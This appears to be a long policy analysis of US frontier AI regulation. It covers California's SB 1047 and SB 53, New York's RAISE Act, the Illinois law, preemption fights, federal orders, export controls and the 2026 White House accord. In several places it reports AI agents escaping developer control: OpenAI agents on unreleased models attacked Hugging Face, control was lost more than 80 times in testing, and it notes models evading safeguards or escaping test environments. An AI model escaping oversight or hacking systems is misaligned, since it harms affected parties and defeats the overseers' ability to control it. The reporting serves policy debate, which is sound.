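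Coxon was credible partly because he gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of them vested. However, he had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation therefore expressed an informed opinion about where the race was heading, but it gave regulators no specific wrongdoing to investigate.

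Outsiders learned more from Anthropic's response. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at the company and leads its work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Employees need protection if they are to reveal more than their opinions. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to do. It released former employees from the terms after the terms became public. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. The law gives much less help to people who have resigned and want to warn the public through the press.

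Outside critics have come under pressure too. In 2025, while defending against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then sponsoring. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his group afterwards.

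OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, a competitor, was paying its critics. This was a fair question about some of them, since Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the case and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. The relevance of messages about a state safety bill to his lawsuit is less clear. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that "this doesn't seem great". Responding to a subpoena, even one with a legitimate purpose, can take a group with a handful of staff weeks and lead to legal fees it can't easily afford.

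### Who pays for the campaigns

Opponents often say that the safety movement represents a few rich donors, and the criticism has some basis. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, has funded many of the other groups. If either donor lost interest, much of the field would shrink. Unions and churches depend less on any one donor because they are funded by small payments from their members.

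Money from AI companies and their shareholders raises a different problem, because a group that hoped to receive some would have a reason to prefer rules those companies would accept. Brad Carson was president of ARI when he helped launch Public First, whose nonprofit has since taken money from Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Amodei has written that its founders will give away 80% of their wealth. After a public offering at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, their donations could exceed everything that campaigners have raised so far.

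Donors may influence which arguments a group never makes, though they don't determine whether an argument is correct. A reasonable test of a group's independence is whether it ever asks for something that would hurt its donors. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and it attacked Anthropic just before the sale that would enrich that company's early investors. Groups can also publish their donors and refuse money from developers, though they will be smaller as a result.

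The same test applies to industry groups that look like public coalitions. Facebook provided the initial money for the American Edge Project, which presented itself as a coalition of concerned citizens and businesses while it campaigned against stricter regulation of technology companies. Chamber of Progress is a less clear case. The November 2026 article *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) calls it a coalition in the headline, while WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) more plainly calls it a "tech industry policy group". Chamber of Progress names its corporate partners and says they have no vote on its positions. It also opposed SB 53, so a legislator has reason to ask which federal standards it wants and whether they would replace California's.

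### Present harms and extinction

Groups concerned with discrimination or child safety can support the same rules as people who fear human extinction, even though some on each side still consider the other's concerns minor or a distraction. Independent audits, for example, can look for bias as well as dangerous abilities. Rumman Chowdhury, who audits AI systems for present harms, signed the November statement alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

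Cooperation becomes difficult when Congress can offer one side what it wants while hurting the other. For example, a bill might set strict standards for frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws on chatbots and discrimination, and catastrophic-risk groups would be tempted to accept it. The Senate letter's demand for a federal floor guards against that bargain, which is probably why consumer and child-safety groups could sign a document mostly about frontier risk. The signers still left extra protections for children using chatbots out of their minimum conditions, writing only that these "deserve Congress's attention". The two sides had cooperated more easily in the 2025 campaign against a federal moratorium on state AI laws because both stood to lose.

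### Strong polls and weak pressure

Voters tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and in a British survey 89% wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Politicians have mostly been able to ignore this opinion because few people choose a candidate on the issue. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found a similar pattern across nearly 1,800 US policy questions. After they controlled for the preferences of rich people and organised interests, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy.

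Campaigners who talk about extinction may be choosing the topic least likely to move the public to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. The trial scored each harm by how willing it made people to act. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The trial measured ordinary citizens' responses after a short reading, and ControlAI's record suggests that extinction is a much more effective topic in private meetings with politicians.

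A campaign can start from a harm that people already feel and end with a much broader law. Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. Her father's campaign began with what Instagram had shown her, and it helped produce the Online Safety Act of 2023, which governs how platforms design their services. Anger about data centres could broaden in the same way, from electricity bills to the AI companies and what they are building. But legislators can satisfy most of those protesters by making developers pay for their own power, and the AI race would continue.

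## State laws and the attempts to override them

Every American statute written specifically for frontier developers is a state law. States have a general power to legislate for public safety without permission from Congress. A federal bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature. In a state that one party controls, a determined legislator can sometimes get a bill to the governor within a year. California also had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI firms in 2024, according to Governor Gavin Newsom.

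States have become more active as Congress has stalled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the previous year.

### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject by statute. Even if a federal statute doesn't mention state law, a court can set a state law aside when a company can't obey both, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. These three grounds are currently of little use against state frontier AI laws, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

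Congress can set minimum standards and let states go further, or it can bar states from exceeding the federal standards. It can also forbid state laws without replacing them. A president can't do any of this alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies and doesn't bind states. The administration can withhold grants from states over their laws if Congress has allowed it to attach that condition, or it can ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional.

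Opponents of a state law can argue that it unconstitutionally burdens commerce between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. Opponents can also argue that a law unconstitutionally forces companies to speak, which is a greater threat to laws that rely on disclosure.

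### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk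 of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The Attorney General could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

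Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored Wiener's bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Supporters argued that the companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, and that the $100 million threshold spared start-ups.

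OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would "threaten growth, slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. He also argued that the federal government should set the rules on national security risks. Meta had a more specific concern because it published its models for anyone to download and modify. Developers that publish models this way can't shut down the copies or foresee every alteration, so they might have stopped publishing them rather than accept liability. Several academic AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, opposed the bill partly for this reason.

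Some members of Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called it "ill informed".

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. Earlier changes added the $100 million threshold and limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed new state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American negligence law. The August changes also narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse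 it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill.

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. Two weeks earlier he had said publicly that he feared a chilling effect on the industry, especially on open-source development.

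Newsom's objection to regulating by size doesn't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and puts its heavier duties only on companies with large revenues. The bills differed mainly in what they required of developers. SB 1047 could have stopped a release and exposed a company to a nine-figure fine.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend an approach to frontier models. They favoured transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. In a California State Senate press release, he said the bill would put the companies' voluntary commitments into law to establish a level playing field. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the corporate law firm Skadden, notes that the act creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

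The act mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents reported to it, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

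Late amendments weakened SB 53 before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They moved assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures and made the summaries sent to the state confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Most of the changes were concessions to developers, though the business groups that had pressed for amendments still had reason to want more.

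The last two changes look more serious after the events of July 2026. OpenAI's agents were running on unreleased models when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, so the relevant risk assessment was of the kind that legislators had made confidential. The attack exposed data, but no injuries have been reported. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a separate category covers models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards, which might include escaping from a test environment. But a company can more easily dispute whether evasion was deliberate than whether it lost control.

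### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, by Assemblyman Alex Bores, kept the strongest part of SB 1047, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would later pass changes she wanted. New York governors can sign bills on such terms, and the threat of a veto gives legislators a strong reason to agree. In her accompanying memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

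The amendments brought the act close to California's law, with similar disclosure duties and a $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They moved the start of enforcement to January 2027. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

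New York also gained a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. California officials can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, which take effect only if legislators pass them. If the New York office uses its power and a later governor supports it, the state may therefore end up with stricter duties than California, even though Hochul weakened the original bill.

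In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It follows the same model but adds yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. An auditor must check whether a company obeys its own policies, which neither California nor New York requires. A company with weak policies can still pass the audit. The bill passed with almost unanimous support from both parties.

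### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. That February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group's head, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI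 learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. He also accuses it of withholding details he had subpoenaed. If these allegations are true, a state needs both a reporting law that covers incidents that hurt nobody and an official with the power to demand documents.

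OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on any of this yet.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, although California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

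### The ten-year moratorium

Before California passed SB 53, the industry had tried to stop state AI laws altogether. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

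The Senate considered the bill under budget rules that require only a simple majority but exclude provisions with no real connection to federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so a state that enforced its AI laws would risk losing some of its funding. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pressed for the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote against it, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. Child-safety groups, unions, civil rights organisations and AI safety groups also opposed it, and Dario Amodei argued against it publicly. The opponents wanted to protect different laws. Few people in Tennessee would have worried about a ban on enforcing SB 53, but the moratorium also threatened Tennessee's law against copying musicians'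 voices, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from the state, wanted to keep.

Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exemptions for laws protecting children and performers' likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics pointed out that companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any of them. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and moved to delete the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

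The vote count exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Once the deal collapsed, the moratorium had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The defeat still showed that a few Republican senators could block preemption when their own governors and voters objected.

### The executive order and the proposals of 2026

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

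The order directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws. It also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from some states. The White House promised to spare laws that protect consumers and children, the areas where the moratorium had met the most resistance. As of mid-June 2026, ABC News had found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the threat, saying her state was "pretty independent."

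Companies have also sued. Musk's xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj explains that the California suit rests on trade-secret protection and the right not to be forced to speak. A broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they also require companies to publish information. OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed the training-data law without suing.

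Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft bill on 4 June 2026. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, which was stricter than any state's requirement. In return, it would have barred states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

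Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the bargain, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a year, preemption proposals had narrowed from blocking almost every state AI law for ten years to blocking only state laws on AI development for three. None of the main federal bills pending in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

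### One rule book or fifty

The companies' best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a frontier model once and releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state sets the rules for the whole country. About seven in eight Americans live outside California and can't vote for its legislators. If several states demand different tests, definitions, auditors and deadlines, a company's safety staff may spend their time on paperwork instead of studying the model. One state could even require a company to publish a risk assessment that another required it to keep secret.

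States also lack the means to judge some of the dangers they legislate about. The federal government has classified intelligence and weapons scientists, and it can negotiate with China. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, it makes little sense for California and New York to assess it separately. Trump also argues that conflicting state rules would slow American companies and help China overtake them.

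This is a good case for a national law, and many supporters of state laws agree with it. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The dispute is mostly over what happens before such a law exists and how strict it would be. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. A weak federal law that barred stronger state laws would have much the same effect, but would let Congress say it had acted.

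The present state laws are also less burdensome than talk of fifty rule books suggests. Their heavier duties fall only on the largest developers. A company can meet both California's and New York's usual deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, the shorter of the two. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and Illinois copied from both. The differences will grow if New York's office writes detailed rules, but Congress could then resolve particular conflicts without abolishing the laws.

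California's legislators accepted a version of the companies' argument when they added a late amendment to SB 53 that stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models. But the state replaced local rules with its own law, whereas supporters of federal preemption have so far failed to replace state laws with a federal one.

State laws may also make a federal law possible. Companies that face no rules have little reason to want Congress to act, but a growing number of state laws might lead them to accept a fairly strict national standard in exchange for uniformity. A moratorium on state laws would give them that uniformity before they had accepted any such standard. Advocates of state laws risk holding out for a better bargain while models improve faster than any legislature can respond.

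### The November 2026 state elections

Democrats also won state races in November. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidates.

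The election results may not automatically lead to new frontier AI laws. Many of the winning candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which voters notice more than a model's safety framework. One Democratic governor also vetoed SB 1047, and another weakened the RAISE Act.

The new attorneys general may matter sooner than the new governors, because they can sue under existing law. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to assess their exposure in states that had elected new attorneys general, to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments matched what they told regulators. As Bonta's suit shows, a broken safety promise can be evidence of deception even if no AI law required the company to keep it. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or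 vaguer ones.

### When lobbying blocks a law and when it narrows one

The three best-known bills began with very different ambitions, but none of them became law with a power to stop a release.

| Bill | Strongest version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, yearly audits, fines of up to 10% of training compute | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Disclosure, fines of up to $10 million | Disclosure, fines of up to $1 million |
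| RAISE Act | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Disclosure, a regulator with rule-making power, fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

In both California and New York, the decisive concessions came from the governor or under the threat of a veto. Legislators passed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act by wide margins despite heavy lobbying, but opponents then had to persuade only the governor. Governors also have to consider the state's economy and the threat that companies will leave. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, while Hochul used the possibility of a veto to get the RAISE Act rewritten. Unlike Newsom in 2024, Hochul had a model for compromise in California's later law, which several companies had already accepted.

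Divisions within the industry probably helped SB 53 too. Anthropic endorsed it, which made it hard for other developers to claim that its requirements were impossible to meet. Anthropic had been much less supportive of SB 1047. But SB 53 was easier to support because it mostly required what Anthropic already did, so the endorsement may have resulted from the bill's mildness as much as it contributed to the bill's success.

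Illinois legislators went beyond disclosure and required audits. The industry had fought audits in SB 1047, but two years later the Illinois requirement passed almost unanimously. An audit of a company's own policies is a much smaller imposition than a ban on release, and by 2026 the other two states had made the rest of the Illinois bill familiar. States may be able to add duties one at a time that they could not have imposed all at once.

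The moratorium reversed the usual positions, because the companies needed a new law and their opponents only had to stop it. Money and access had helped the industry win concessions from individual governors, but they were not enough to hold a Senate majority together when attorneys general, governors and parents' groups in the senators' own states opposed it.

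## How Washington has responded to claims of frontier risk

The federal government has usually responded to warnings about frontier AI by asking companies for promises. It has gone further twice. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, a requirement that lasted less than 15 months. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take two models off the market. Congress has held hearings on the subject since 2023 but has not passed a law to govern frontier models.

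### From a Senate hearing to an executive order

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked for a licensing agency, independent audits and safety tests, including one of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them before. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than a new agency, while Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, supported creating one.

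The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing framework that September, but the Senate never voted on it.

The White House could act sooner, because voluntary commitments don't need a vote in Congress. On 21 July 2023 it announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed, among other things, to let outsiders as well as staff test new models for dangers, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies didn't have to change their existing products. The administration and the companies presented the commitments as a temporary measure until regulations covered the same issues. According to AGORA, the administration also announced that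 it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

Biden signed the order on 30 October. To bind companies without Congress, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. By outside estimates, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computing operations in the general threshold, so the order was meant for the next generation of models. The order didn't let officials stop a release, even if the test results were bad.

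Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this, describing the order as a hindrance to innovation. By outside estimates, the first models above the threshold came out only weeks later, so the duty ended just as it would have begun to matter. California's legislators later put the same threshold into SB 53. Supporters of binding rules want Congress to act, and their main practical reason is that a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, while repealing a statute takes a vote.

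### The testing institute and its new name

The Biden administration also founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The institute couldn't require companies to submit models, so it depended on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release.

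In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government, with instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules and assess foreign AI systems. It kept the job of testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its role changed less than its new name suggests.

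In May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with developers, allowing tests before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the director's job after four days and that Chris Fall had replaced him. This instability matters more now that members of Congress want to give CAISI real powers.

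### Mythos and the summer of improvised control

Much of the pressure for that testing came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The administration, which had come to office promising to remove barriers to AI, now had to decide whether it wanted access to such models before their public release.

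Trump shelved a draft executive order in May, then signed a weaker version on 2 June after senior aides told him that the government couldn't put off a framework forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given officials access to the most advanced models 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days, and companies could decline because the framework was voluntary. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "an important step in the right direction" but insufficient without a power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026).

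The government soon found such a power in export controls. Later in June it imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune "effectively" took the models off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before letting them return. American export rules can restrict access by foreigners inside the country as well as abroad, so a company that sells to anyone with an account may find it simplest to stop selling. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced that it had shown the government a cybersecurity model in advance. Sharing models with the government remained formally voluntary, but Anthropic's loss of two products for weeks gave other companies a strong reason to do it.

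Members of Congress from both parties complained that they couldn't tell what the rules were. In a June letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked the Commerce Department what standards and "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied. On 4 August the White House reviewed an evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office. By then the United States had something close to licensing for frontier models, but without published criteria.

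### The agents' attacks and the September warnings

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave legislators a real incident to respond to. On 23 July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same day, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to their June draft, which they had begun well before the attack.

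The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was a direct response to the July statement on controlling the pace of AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, had signed the statement by the time the bill was introduced. The bill would have CAISI track how much AI systems contribute to the research behind their successors. This is a modest measure, but a government that wanted to limit self-improvement would first need that information.

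The warnings became much louder in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He admitted that he had heard about the existential threat "for years", which suggests that the warnings had achieved little until an AI system attacked somebody.

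Within a week of Coxon's resignation, senators had three proposals to consider: Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, Hawley's safety bill and John Kennedy's "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Three years after their licensing framework, Hawley and Blumenthal were again asking the leadership for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

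The House was no faster. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked its leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the leadership had brought none to the floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The majority's leaders still had to schedule votes on the bills, and the midterms were seven weeks away.

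### The White House accord

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

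The text fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the closest account of its four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
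2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, and accepted that it might "eventually" make sense to turn the measures into law.

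The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by applying its controls during training. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. The clause about hacking clearly responds to that attack and to similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta.

The accord's four layers resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts, in which staff follow controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm gives an opinion and an independent committee of directors supervises. But the accord has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse in 2001 to give such checks legal backing. The act created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies, made the directors' committee responsible for hiring those auditors, and made executives liable to prison for knowingly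 certifying false accounts.

This leaves the outside auditor as the weakest part. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells technology assessments, and would gain from stricter requirements. But she asked a good question in Fortune, in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026): "Who audits the AI auditors?" A company may choose an evaluator that depends on it for future work, and no public body would inspect the evaluator.

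Even capable and honest auditors under the accord, like those in Illinois, would check a company only against its own rules. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare accounts with standards that the company didn't write. The four layers don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, tell the government about an incident, or delay a model that fails. They also set no limit on the speed of development, which was the subject of Amodei's warning.

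Board oversight is also stronger at some companies than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who obstruct him. A board committee at a company with dispersed shareholders can more easily disagree with the chief executive.

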